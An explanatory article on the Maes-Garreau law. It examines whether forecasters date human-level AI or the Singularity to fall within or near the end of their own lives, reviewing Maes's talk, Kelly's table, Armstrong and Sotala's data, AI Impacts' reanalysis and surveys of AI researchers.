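# Motivated reasoning and author bias in forecasts of AI and the Singularity

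## What is the claim about Singularity dates and their authors?

Author bias in forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) is the influence of a forecaster's own hopes, fears, career or money on the date they give. Many of these forecasts give a date for human-level AI, meaning AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. Some writers call this artificial general intelligence (AGI). Other forecasts date the Singularity, a predicted point at which AI surpasses people and speeds up change so much that nobody can foresee what follows. The best-known charge against these forecasters, called the Maes-Garreau law, is that they choose dates they can hope to live to see. The usual explanation is motivated reasoning, which means searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants.

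### Maes's talk in 1993

In 1993, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz, Austria. Some of her colleagues hoped to survive death by mind uploading, or copying their minds into a computer. Prominent backers of the idea at MIT included Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. He wrote in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* that people would eventually replace their brains entirely and could then choose how long to live, "with the option of immortality".

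Maes gathered as many people as she could find who had publicly predicted uploading and plotted each predicted date alongside the year the predictor would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for whom she had worked as a postdoctoral researcher, attended the talk and later described it in a book. In his account, which Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints, the two years matched for every person, and he joked that the technology would arrive "just in the nick of time".

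That is nearly all the evidence from the talk. According to Kevin Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), Maes neither wrote it up nor kept the data. The contents list in Ars Electronica's *Festival-Program 1993* (1993) includes only a different text by Maes, "Building Artificial Creatures". So nobody can now check how many people were on her graph, who they were, or how close a predicted year had to be to the year someone turned seventy for her to count it as a match. Seventy is also an awkward measure of lifespan. It is the biblical figure, but people already in their sixties in 1993 could expect to live well beyond it.

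The predicted event also changed between accounts, from uploading in Brooks's to the Singularity in Kelly's. Kelly connects the two through a belief he attributes to Maes's colleagues, that the first superhuman AI would quickly work out how to upload a human mind. A person who believes this would expect to live forever if they survived until the Singularity, but a person who doesn't would have no such reason to see AI's arrival as a rescue from death. *The Maes-Garreau Law*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI forecasts, similarly says that if the wish to avoid death drives the pattern, it should be much stronger in predictions of uploading or the Singularity than in predictions of human-level AI. It should presumably be weaker still for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it resembles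 a human mind.

The colleagues who were counting on uploading were all men. Maes, as Kelly quotes her, conjectured that women may feel less desire for immortality in silicon because pregnancy and birth already give them a concrete, physical experience of making a copy of oneself. Neither she nor Kelly tested the idea, and it could not be tested on a group without women. The small number of women in computer science at the time might explain their absence just as well.

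### From an anecdote to a law

Joel Garreau, a journalist at *The Washington Post*, noticed the same hope while reporting on believers in the Singularity for his book *Radical Evolution*. According to Kelly, Garreau extended the claim to any technology that looks achievable, whether or not it would defeat death. He suggested that when people begin to imagine such a technology, they tend to place it in the near future, within their own lifetimes.

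Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, was among those who independently had the same suspicion. In his July 2005 *Scientific American* column, *Hope Springs Eternal*, he wrote that he grew doubtful whenever people argued that "the Big Thing" would happen in their lifetime. His targets included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the Singularity, religious believers awaiting the Second Coming, and secular prophets of doom, who in his view typically expect civilisation to collapse within their own time. Wishful thinking doesn't easily explain the doom-sayers' dates, since few people want a collapse, but Shermer's answer was that they expect to be among the survivors.

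Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, made the hunch precise by defining the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while its author is still alive. For someone who can expect to live *n* more years, the point is *n* − 1 years away. Kelly's Maes-Garreau law is that most of the favourable predictions about future technology will fall no later than that point. The law as he worded it does not cover predictions of disaster.

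Kelly also tried to replace the lost data. With a researcher's help, he collected all the predictions of the Singularity he could find and charted the predicted dates against the authors' dates of birth. In about half the cases the author would live to see the predicted date, and he took this as support for Maes and Garreau.

Kelly's count only weakly supports the law he proposed. The law says that most predictions fall within the predictor's lifetime, but he found that half did, and only by assuming that everyone lives to be 100. Many individual cases depend on that assumption. Alan Turing, for example, wrote in 1950 that machines would do well at his imitation game in about fifty years. He would have turned 88 in 2000, so his prediction falls within a lifespan of 100 years but misses Maes's yardstick of seventy by 18 years. AI Impacts concludes that Kelly's search supports only a very weakened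 version of the law, that many people predict AI within their lifetime. Kelly acknowledged that he had not looked at many other kinds of prediction to confirm the general claim.

### What was wrong with the table of dates

Kelly gave no references for his dates. Readers who knew the work of the people in the table soon objected that the single years were misleading, some grossly so.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is listed with a Singularity date of 2004. That year probably comes from *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), where it is a date for hardware. Bostrom used an estimate that matching the human brain requires 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>, about six doublings short. If speed doubled every twelve months, the best experimental machines would reach the target in 2004, and if it doubled every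 eighteen months, in 2008. With a more demanding estimate of 10<sup>17</sup> operations, the dates became 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might then wait up to ten more years for access to such machines, and someone would still have to solve the software problem. Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would come within the first third of the 21st century, and in other work he spread his probability over the whole century and beyond.

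The table lists 2005 for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then working to bring the Singularity about. That date was the early end of a range that ran to 2020, and it was also a goal. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed 2010 as the target for completing a self-improving AI, with 2005 preferable, and stated that he was describing how to change the future, not projecting its course. A target is supposed to reflect what its author wants, so treating it as a forecast creates the appearance of wishful thinking.

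Minsky was assigned 2070, although he had also given an estimate of 5 to 500 years. The rule that gives Yudkowsky the early end of his range would not give Minsky 2070. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, met the same difficulty with a larger database, in which few authors had stated a plain date for human-level AI. Armstrong applied a fixed procedure, taking the midpoint of a range, the year to which an author gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's estimate in a survey. He still had to judge whether a phrase like "during this century" was a range or a deadline, but the procedure treats hopeful and gloomy authors alike.

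Kurzweil's entry of 2045 shows how much the choice of event matters. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces that date largely to a projection of computing hardware. In *The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil also expects that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse like a person. He was born in 1948, so he would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, and he fits the law very well or poorly depending on which date a critic picks. If the motive is survival, neither date is quite right, because he expected life extension and brain emulation to arrive in the decade before 2045.

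Kelly's search also seems to have missed authors who discussed the Singularity without using that word. Critics were surprised that it omitted Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. They also named Stephen Hawking, Daniel Dennett and Martin Rees, whom they described as expecting superintelligent AI only long after their own deaths. Including people like these would have lowered Kelly's share of one half.

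How much these faults matter depends on the question. Changing Bostrom's date from 2004 to the early 2030s, when he would be about sixty, doesn't affect a count of who will live to see the date, but it matters a great deal to whether the date falls near the end of his life.

### A weak version and a strong version

People use the name "Maes-Garreau law" for two different claims. Kelly's wording makes the weak claim, that the predicted date falls within the author's lifetime. Brooks's anecdote and Kelly's retelling of it suggest a stronger claim, that the date falls close to the author's expected death. Armstrong and Sotala tested the strong claim, and their perfect example is an author who predicts AI for the very end of their own life.

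Two measures distinguish the claims. A forecast's horizon is the number of years between the day a person makes it and the date it predicts. The lifespan gap is the predicted date minus the year the author can expect to die, so it is negative if the author can expect to live to see the event. The weak version requires only that most gaps be negative, while the strong version requires that they be close to zero.

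The table compares two hypothetical groups of forecasters, assuming that everyone lives to 80. One group has no interest in their own survival and always answers "twenty years from now". The other follows the strong version exactly.

| Age at forecast | Lifespan gap of someone who always answers "20 years" | Horizon of someone who follows the strong version |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −30 | 50 years |
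| 45 | −15 | 35 years |
| 60 | 0 | 20 years |
| 70 | +10 | 10 years |

The habitual forecast of "twenty years" easily satisfies the weak version when the forecaster is 30 or 45, even though it has nothing to do with anyone's death. If the assumed lifespan is raised to 100, as Kelly did, all four of these forecasters predict dates within their own lives. We should therefore expect many predictions to fall within the author's lifetime whenever horizons are short and authors are not very old, so a high count is hardly evidence for the strong version. Even a gap of zero can be a coincidence, because a group of sixty-year-olds who all say "twenty years" would roughly reproduce Maes's graph.

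The last column distinguishes the strong version, which requires the horizon to shrink by one year for each additional year of the author's age, so younger authors should give more distant dates. Statistical tests on larger collections of predictions look for that pattern or for gaps clustered around zero.

Some authors do not fit either measure neatly. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds more than a year of remaining life expectancy each year. Someone who expects to reach it has no expected year of death, so the gap can't be calculated. Kelly saw a milder form of this problem, which is that the Maes-Garreau point moves later as lives lengthen. He also admitted to sharing the hope of the people in his chart that they might extend their lives past the Singularity and live forever.

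### An explanation without a wish

Kelly offered a second explanation, which gets less attention than the first and does not depend on what forecasters want. He argued that because change seems to be accelerating, it has become very hard for people to picture the world after their own death. People forecast what they can picture, so their predictions will fall within their lifetimes.

Kelly used the example of 2040, roughly when he expected most of the baby boom generation to have died. He noted that forecasters expected several other things around the same date: China's economy would overtake that of the United States, the world's population would peak, and a desktop computer would match the processing power of a human brain. None of these would save anyone's life. The list is thin evidence, since Kelly chose the items himself and a generation born around 1950 with a lifespan of 80 years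 would reach its limit in 2030, ten years before his date. But his explanation can be tested against wishful thinking. If the cause is a failure of imagination, people should place dull and unwelcome events inside their lifetimes about as often as the ones they long for.

### Four ways an author can influence a date

Kelly's two explanations both concern how a person arrives at a belief. A collection of forecasts can also lean towards its authors' interests because of who is in it, or because what they say in public differs from what they think. Some apparent bias may instead reflect differences in what forecasters know. It helps to separate wishful reasoning, selection, self-serving public statements, and honest differences in information, because each should produce a different pattern in the data.

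Wishful reasoning changes what an author believes. Psychologists use the term desirability bias for judging an event more likely, or nearer, because one wants it. Whether this bias occurs is a question for experiments. If it affects AI forecasts, people who hope for more from AI should expect it sooner, and if authors hope AI will let them escape death, their predicted dates should depend on their age. Anonymity should make little difference, because these authors believe their own forecasts.

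People can notice that they have a stake in a date without changing the date to suit themselves. *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, a 2001 message to a mailing list, quotes a baby boomer who compares proposed dates for the Singularity with the writer's age. The writer would be 83 in 2035, which would be a stretch, and calls 2025 "a more comfortable target". The 2008 date would come before retirement. The writer clearly has a stake in these dates, but other people proposed them.

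Wishes can also push dates later, or to "never". In *Flesh and Machines*, which also describes Maes's talk, Brooks (2002) accuses sceptics of machine consciousness of being led by their emotions. He writes that the philosopher John Searle's arguments are really based on an unwillingness to give up the specialness of being human. Brooks cannot know Searle's motives any more than Maes could know her colleagues', and he gives no test of the charge. But it does show that people on either side of the argument could have a motive for their view.

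A selection effect is a slant in a set of forecasts that comes from who is in the set rather than how they reasoned. Somebody who expects uploading in the year 2300 has little reason to announce it. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions* made this point about AI in general, saying that people are more likely to think the subject worth raising in public if they think the date is near. Maes began with people who had made public predictions, so selection alone could have filled her graph with dates within their lifetimes. It would not obviously line those dates up with their seventieth birthdays, so the lost detail about how closely they matched is important. Selection would show up as a difference between the forecasts of volunteers and those of people a researcher picks for some other reason, such as everyone at a conference or a group of superforecasters. Superforecasters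 are people selected for unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, mostly on geopolitical events.

An author may believe one date but give another because it benefits them. Armstrong describes the stereotype of an expert who predicts a technology far enough away that they will have retired if it fails to appear, but near enough that they get credit for working on it now. In the version he and Sotala tested, that means fifteen to twenty-five years away. If authors choose dates this way, those at similar career stages should predict similar horizons, whatever they expect about their own deaths, and an author's answer should change with the audience or with a new job. The incentive can also favour caution. After the AI boom of the 1980s collapsed, some researchers avoided public predictions for fear of raising expectations and harming the field again.

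Authors can give different dates because they have different information, which can look like bias from outside but isn't. Bostrom's dates for brain-like hardware ran from 2004 to 2024, depending on the speed of the brain and the doubling time of computers. Two authors who disagree about those numbers will give different dates even if neither has a motive to prefer one, and an author who works close to the technology may have better numbers. If different information explains the disagreement, it should narrow once people share what they know, and the better-informed group should be more accurate. Age should hardly matter, since a thirty-year-old and a seventy-year-old who read the same evidence on the same day should name the same year.

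One person can take all four routes. Someone who longs to be uploaded may study AI for that reason, learn things that outsiders don't know, take a job that depends on the field looking promising, and publish a forecast because the date looks close. So if enthusiasts give early dates, any of the four routes could explain it. To tell them apart, researchers need comparisons in which only one thing differs, such as asking the same question of young and old people, of volunteers and a random sample, or of the same people in public and in private.

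## Do predicted dates for human-level AI fall near their authors' expected deaths?

Predicted dates for human-level AI probably cluster only weakly, if at all, around their authors' expected deaths. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute compared predicted dates with authors' lifespans, using a larger collection of predictions than Kelly's. Few of the dates fell close to the author's expected death. AI Impacts later cleaned up the collection and found almost no connection between an author's age and how far away the predicted date was. But the samples are small and the data rough, so they can't rule out a modest effect.

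### The collection of predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter built the collection for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They searched the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950 and found 257. These included predictions without dates, such as the argument that computers can't think because they don't have bodies. Armstrong could interpret only 95 as giving a date for human-level AI.

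That is a small part of the predictions people have made. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, although that total includes surveys as well as individual statements.

Armstrong took the midpoint of any range. Some authors had predicted a childlike or superintelligent machine rather than human-level AI, and he used their dates unchanged because there were few of either kind, in roughly equal numbers. Such errors may cancel out in an average, but each lifespan gap is calculated from one person's prediction, so any error in that date remains.

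How we interpret a vague prediction can determine whether its author seems to fit the Maes-Garreau law. Suppose a 50-year-old who expects to die at 80 writes that AI will arrive "within thirty years". If we treat this as a deadline, the predicted date is 30 years away and the lifespan gap is zero, which fits the law exactly. If we treat it as a range starting today and use the midpoint, the predicted date is 15 years away and the gap is −15 years. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* argues that people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably don't mean dates fifty years apart, as using the midpoint can imply.

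Armstrong was open about these choices. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he released a version of the spreadsheet without his own estimates so that others could make theirs, and asked them to choose their criteria beforehand. He also pointed out that the collection included his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

### Sotala's counts

Sotala posted his analysis in the comments on Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions*. He first tested the weak version of the law, assuming that everyone lives to 80. For 65 predictions, he either knew the author's age or the author would obviously be dead by the predicted date. The predicted date fell within the author's lifetime in 31 cases and after it in 34. Several people appeared more than once, so he repeated the count with only each person's earliest prediction. That left 46 people, of whom 19 gave a date within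 their own lifetime.

Kelly's law requires a majority, and both 48% and 41% fall short. The gap is small enough that a different assumption about lifespans could produce a majority.

For the strong version, Sotala calculated lifespan gaps for 37 of his 46 people, presumably leaving out the nine whose ages he didn't know. Only 6 of the 37 gaps (16%) were within five years of zero. Including the other nine lowers the share to 13%, since their predicted dates were too late for any of them to be a near match.

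Sotala published all 37 gaps, which range from −41 to +184 years, with the middle half between −10 and +30. The typical author predicted AI for a date 19 years before or after their own expected death. The median gap, two years after expected death, resembles Maes's graph only because about as many authors expected to live to see AI as expected to miss it. The median could be zero even if half the authors gave dates forty years before their deaths and half gave dates forty years after.

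### Why the published figure is higher

In their paper, Armstrong and Sotala report that 12 of 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the author's expected death. They don't explain why they have 55 gaps when Sotala's list had 37. They probably put repeated predictions back in, since Sotala had removed 19 predictions by leaving out repeats (going from 65 to 46), close to the 18 gaps added in the paper. If so, 6 of those 18 gaps were close to zero, about twice the rate among people's first predictions.

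Repeated predictions by the same person can raise the share that fit the law without any new person fitting it, because someone who sticks to a date keeps the same lifespan gap however old they get. Kurzweil, for example, would turn 80 in 2028, so each time a database records him predicting AI for 2029, it gains another gap of +1 year. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, lists Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, who told the story of Maes's talk, among five people who appear in the data at least twice. Grace's main finding was that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column when they compared experts with non-experts, but the lifespan gaps do not depend on that column.

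The 16% figure is a better test of the law because it counts each person once. But the two results hardly conflict, because a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 31% could easily produce 6 matches among 37 people.

Armstrong and Sotala's graph may also mislead, because it shows only gaps of up to thirty years. On Sotala's list, that limit would remove 12 of the 37 people, all of whom are far from fitting the law.

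### How many matches chance would produce

Whether 16% is a lot depends on how many matches we would see if age had no influence on the dates. Armstrong and Sotala did not calculate this. A reader of *AI timeline predictions* asked what the data would look like if predictions were paired with ages at random, and the reply was that the real data looked roughly like random pairings.

Chance can produce a surprising number of matches. If forecasters aged 40, 50 and 60 all expect to die at 80, they have 40, 30 and 20 years left. If each picks a horizon of 20, 30 or 40 years at random, there are nine possible pairings of age and horizon. The table gives the lifespan gap for each.

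| Age (years left) | Horizon of 20 years | Horizon of 30 years | Horizon of 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (40 left) | −20 | −10 | 0 |
| 50 (30 left) | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| 60 (20 left) | 0 | +10 | +20 |

The pairings were drawn from a hat without regard to anyone's age. Three of the nine match the forecaster's year of death exactly, and six fall within the forecaster's lifetime. These totals are therefore not evidence that a third of forecasters predict AI for the year they die, or that two thirds expect to live to see it.

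The example exaggerates the problem because its horizons exactly equal the number of years these people have left to live. Real horizons vary more, so fewer will match by accident. But many real forecasters are middle-aged, and over a third of the predictions in the collection lie 15 to 25 years ahead, so some accidental matches are bound to occur. The number of matches found means little until we know how many to expect by chance.

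Sotala's list allows a rough check even without the ages. If authors tended to predict dates near their own expected deaths, there should be more gaps around zero than on either side of it. The list shows no such peak. Six gaps lie between −5 and +5, compared with seven in the eleven years just before (−16 to −6) and four in the eleven years just after (+6 to +16).

A believer in the law could reply that people want AI to arrive shortly before they die, when it could still save them. This fits the data a bit better, with nine gaps between −10 and 0, compared with three in the eleven years before and six in the eleven years after. But nine is a small number, and it depends on boundaries chosen after looking at the data. People aged about fifty would also produce this bump if they gave ordinary horizons of twenty to thirty years. Armstrong thought one could possibly argue from the graph that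 fifty-year-olds tend to predict AI just within their lifetimes, but that the effect was very weak.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) wrote that their data showed the law was false. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) wrote that the same analysis found no evidence for it. The later wording is safer, because a low count can't show that an effect is absent without a baseline to compare it with.

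### Whether horizons shrink with age

A more direct test is whether horizons shrink by one year for each additional year of the author's age, as the strong version requires. This test doesn't require guessing how long people will live, because a 60-year-old has twenty fewer years left than a 40-year-old whether we assume that everyone dies at 70 or at 100.

Sotala's graphs already suggested there was no effect. He noticed that younger people were more likely to predict AI within their own lifetimes, which made sense to him. This would happen if everyone predicted that AI was a similar number of years away, since younger people have longer left to live.

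AI Impacts measured the relationship using its cleaned version of the collection. It removed survey results that the original had counted as single predictions, duplicates, predictions that did not seem to be about general AI, and some entries from biased searches. It also removed predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart, and added some that Wang and Potter had missed. The cleaned version has 65 predictions, which are not the same 65 that Sotala used.

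AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's midpoints. For each statement, it recorded the earliest year by which the author implied that AI was more likely than not, the latest year by which they implied that it was less likely than not, or both. Someone who said only that there would be no AI by 2080 would get only the second date. The median was 2037 for the first date and 2033 for the second, both slightly later than the 2030 that Armstrong's method gave.

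In this set, the correlation between age and predicted time to AI was −0.017, which means there was almost no linear relationship. A correlation of −1 would mean that predicted time to AI falls in a perfectly straight line as age rises. AI Impacts concluded that, if the Maes-Garreau law applies to human-level AI at all, it is very weak or some other effect is masking it.

Older researchers who lived through the collapse of the 1980s AI boom may have learned to give later dates, which could hide the effect of wanting to see AI before they die. A commenter on *2025 in AI predictions*, a newer collection of forecasts by named people, had the impression that older people, usually researchers, expect AI later, but nobody there tested this.

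### What a sample of 65 could miss

If the predictor's age was known for all 65 predictions, a correlation would have to be about 0.25 in either direction to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. The data would then be compatible with any true correlation between roughly −0.26 and +0.23. A true correlation would need to be about −0.34 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. AI Impacts doesn't state how many ages were known. If there were only 40, the 0.25 threshold would rise to about 0.31.

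To see what this means for the law, we have to convert correlations into years. The change in horizon for each additional year of age is

*change in horizon = r × (spread of horizons ÷ spread of ages)*,

where *r* is the correlation and the spreads are standard deviations. For the spread of horizons we can start from the predicted dates in the original collection, which had a standard deviation of 26 years once Armstrong and colleagues had set aside those beyond 2100. Suppose that the horizons have a spread of 30 years and the ages a spread of 12. The strong version, in which the horizon shrinks by a full year for each year of age, would then give a correlation of −12 ÷ 30, or −0.4. That lies outside the range compatible with the data. An effect half as large would give −0.2, which lies inside it.

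So the result counts against the law in its pure form but not against a milder tendency. If a third of authors predicted dates near the end of their lives and the rest ignored their age, the predicted wait would shrink by an average of four months for each year of age, and the correlation would be about −0.13. A correlation that weak would usually not be statistically significant in a sample of 65.

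This is quite plausible, because neither analysis separated authors who hoped AI would save them from those who were indifferent or afraid, and human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from death.

Very distant predicted dates are another problem for the test. The mean date in the cleaned set is 2067 on either of AI Impacts' measures, at least thirty years later than the medians, which the group attributes to a few extreme outliers. If these outliers raised the spread of horizons from 30 years to 60, the full effect would give a correlation of only −0.2, and the test could no longer rule it out. A rank correlation would avoid this problem because it uses only the order of the ages and horizons, so an 800-year horizon would count simply as the longest, but AI Impacts does not report one.

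I would therefore give the near-zero correlation less weight than its second and third decimal places suggest.

 The gap counts matter more here, because one extreme date can't distort them.

### A test that would settle it

A permutation test would supply the missing baseline. It compares the real data with many shuffled versions in which age cannot have played a part:

1. Take one prediction per person and note the person's age at the time and the horizon.
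2. Calculate the lifespan gaps and count how many are within five years of zero.
3. Shuffle the horizons among the people at random, recalculate the gaps and count again.
4. Repeat the shuffle several thousand times and see how often it produces at least as many matches as the real data.

Shuffling keeps the real ages and horizons, including the many horizons of about twenty years, and breaks only the link between them. Chance could explain the matches if half of the shuffles do as well as the real data, but it is a poor explanation if only one in a hundred does.

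The three forecasters in the table are too few to rule out chance. There are six ways to assign them horizons of 20, 30 and 40 years, one each. One gives three matches, three give one match, and two give none. Even if all three had predicted AI for the exact year of their expected death, a random assignment would produce the same result one time in six. With 37 people, a perfect set of matches would be practically impossible by chance, and a moderate excess of matches would also be noticeable.

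The predictions span six decades, and before the 1990s nobody in the collection gave a horizon of more than fifty years. If these earlier forecasters were also younger or older than later ones, age and horizon would appear related simply because both had changed over time. Shuffling only among people who made their predictions in the same decade would deal with this, but it would leave few people to shuffle in the early decades.

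Even a clear positive result would not prove wishful reasoning, because people might publish only dates they could live to see. If everyone expected to live to 80, a 40-year-old could publish any horizon up to 40 years, but a 70-year-old only those up to ten. Older authors would then have shorter horizons even if nobody had changed a date to suit their hopes. Neither Armstrong and Sotala nor AI Impacts reports a permutation test, but the spreadsheets are public and the calculation is short.

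### Which lifespan to assume

Maes assumed a lifespan of 70 years, Sotala 80 and Kelly 100. The choice makes a large difference to the weak version of the law. The table applies all three to Sotala's 37 gaps by moving every expected death ten years earlier for Maes's figure and twenty years later for Kelly's. This is slightly wrong for authors who had already passed the assumed age, but it shows the size of the effect.

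| Assumed age at death | Within five years of death | No later than death |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 8 of 37 (22%) | 11 of 37 (30%) |
| 80 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 18 of 37 (49%) |
| 100 | 3 of 37 (8%) | 27 of 37 (73%) |

The same predictions easily support the weak version under Kelly's assumption but fall far short of it under Maes's. The strong version fits poorly under all three assumptions. Its best result is 22%, using Maes's figure of seventy, whereas Brooks remembered a match for every person.

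Assuming the same lifespan for every author could hide some real matches. A hopeful author's own expected lifespan is what should matter, and this depends on their health, their family and what they think medicine will achieve. Sotala did not look up life expectancies for each age and year, and even those would not show what people privately expected. But these differences would have to be very large to explain his result. If private expectations had a standard deviation of eight years around 80, and every author predicted AI for the year they expected to die, nearly half of the predictions would still fall within five years of the author's 80th birthday, whereas Sotala found that a sixth did.

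### People missing from the data

Someone who thinks AI will never arrive has no predicted date, and so no lifespan gap or horizon. Armstrong noticed that this excluded early sceptics from the dated predictions more often than later ones. In the early days of computing, sceptics tended to call AI impossible, while later sceptics were more likely to say "in a century or two".

Leaving out authors who say AI will never arrive makes the law look better than it should. If four of ten authors expect AI within their lifetimes, four expect it later and two say never, then half of those who gave dates expect to live to see it, but only 40% of all ten do. The omission also hides any bias in the other direction, because a test based on dates excludes authors who declare thinking machines impossible because they dislike the idea.

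Surveys can include people who think human-level AI will never arrive. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which people could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". A researcher could rank "never" as the longest horizon and include those answers when comparing forecasts by age.

Newer public forecasts are unlikely to help much with this test. *2025 in AI predictions* finds a significant cluster of people who expect very large effects from AI by 2030. The median date in the 2012 collection was also 2030, but by 2025 that was only five years away. Someone who expects to die at 80 would have to be 75 for a five-year forecast to match their expected death. Nearly everyone younger would live to see the date, whatever they hoped for, so these forecasts are very weak evidence about the strong version,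 even though they satisfy the weak one almost automatically.

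## Do age and hope predict the date in surveys?

Surveys of AI researchers have found no clear link between how senior people are and when they expect human-level AI. Only one of the large surveys has published a test of whether hope predicts the date, and it found no link either. These results are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. But changing the wording of the question can shift the predicted date by decades, which is more than anyone has found for age or hope.

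### Why a survey is a better test

Kelly's and Armstrong's collections contain only predictions that people chose to publish in their own words. Survey researchers choose whom to ask, put the same question to everyone and know how many people didn't reply.

AI Impacts runs the largest series of these surveys and explains its method in its *FAQ*. For the 2023 survey, the team wrote to around 20,000 researchers, everyone it could contact who had published at one of six leading venues, and 15% replied. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team paid participants, which gave people without strong opinions a reason to reply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. People with a personal interest in the date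 therefore probably didn't dominate the answers.

Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years, 30% within twenty and 60% within forty. The researchers fit a smooth curve to the points and find the year when the chance reaches 50%. In 2023, they entered 100 million years for people who answered "never" to keep them in the sample.

The change in forecasts between surveys is a useful check on the Maes-Garreau law. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. In 2016 the average respondent had started a PhD about nine years earlier. If people typically start at 24, this respondent was about 33 and would be 78 in 2061, which is close to what the strong version of the law predicts. The 2023 respondents had about as much experience, but they would be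 only around 57 in 2047.

Most of that drop came in the fourteen months before October 2023, which included the launch of ChatGPT. The researchers' life expectancies did not fall by thirteen years in that time, so they were more likely responding to the progress they could see.

### Seniority and the date

The drop doesn't show whether older and younger people in the same survey gave different dates. A regression can show this because it estimates how the horizon changes with one characteristic while holding others constant. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a regression on the 2016 survey. It uses the logarithm of each person's horizon, so a one-unit increase in a characteristic with coefficient *b* multiplies the estimated horizon by *e<sup>b</sup>*.

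They measured seniority as the number of years since a person started a PhD. Its coefficient was 0.097, so one extra unit of seniority (presumably one standard deviation, since they standardised the inputs) went with a horizon about 10% longer, whereas the law predicts a shorter one. But the standard error was 0.131, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a horizon 15% shorter to one 42% longer.

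On a horizon of 45 years, 15% is about seven years. In the strong version of the law, each extra year of age shortens the horizon by one year. If one standard deviation of seniority was also seven years, the strong version would be right at the edge of the plausible range, and if the standard deviation was smaller, the data would be compatible with it. Grace and colleagues don't report the standard deviation, so their result is some evidence against the strong version but doesn't rule it out.

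The same regression did find that researchers with a North American undergraduate degree had horizons nearly three times as long as those with an Asian one (a coefficient of 1.05, with a standard error of 0.21). The combined forecasts for the two groups were 74 and 30 years. The regression controlled for seniority, so career stage is unlikely to explain the difference. Many of the respondents with Asian degrees now study or work elsewhere, so their current surroundings are a poor explanation too. The cause could be hope, information or how people answer surveys, and the regression can't distinguish these.

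*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a similar analysis of 289 researchers whom Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019. The analysis used years since undergraduate degree as a stand-in for age. With only demographic factors included, the coefficient was −0.089 (standard error 0.077). This time the sign fits the law, but again the result can't be distinguished from zero. When work experience, expected benefit and the wording of the question were added, the coefficient was −0.070.

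According to the paper's text, only the wording predicted the date in this fuller analysis, but its table also marks an Asian degree as significant at the 5% level. None of the significant results would remain significant after correcting for the number of factors tested, and the researchers ask anyone citing the results to mention this.

Later surveys have not changed this conclusion. An informal reanalysis of the 2022 survey found little or no correlation between years of experience and the predicted date, though more experienced researchers tended to expect AI slightly later. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field or of citations, but the four groups they compared by time in the field included only 208 of the 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts also ran the survey in 2024, but its FAQ appeared before the results.

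Surveys of the public could be better for finding an effect, because they include more old people. But *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter from the AI policy research centre GovAI, breaks down the forecasts of 2,000 Americans by whether they had a degree in computing or engineering, and not by age. It does analyse support for building human-level AI by age. People aged 73 or over were more supportive than others with the same attitude to AI in general. Without this adjustment, older people were the more worried group, so the result doesn't clearly show that they hope AI will arrive in time to save them.

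Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed a random sample of Swedish adults in 2024. They sorted the 1,026 respondents into optimists, ambivalents and sceptics by which of five good and bad effects they expected from AI. Age had no significant overall effect on which group people fell into. However, the groups reflect what people expect AI to do, but not when. Only 28% of respondents thought AI would ever do all types of jobs as well as people, so comparing the dates they predicted would leave out most of the public.

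### What seniority can't show

Seniority is only a rough guide to age, because a person can start a PhD at 22 or at 40. This kind of measurement error usually makes a real effect look smaller. The researcher surveys also include few people near the end of their lives. In 2016 the median career length was six years, and respondents had spent less time in the field than non-respondents (an average of 8.6 years versus 11.1). If only people over sixty adjust their dates to their own lifespans, the effect would almost certainly not show up in these surveys.

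A single survey also can't separate the effects of age from those of generation, so caution among researchers who remember the collapse of the 1980s AI boom could hide an effect of age here too.

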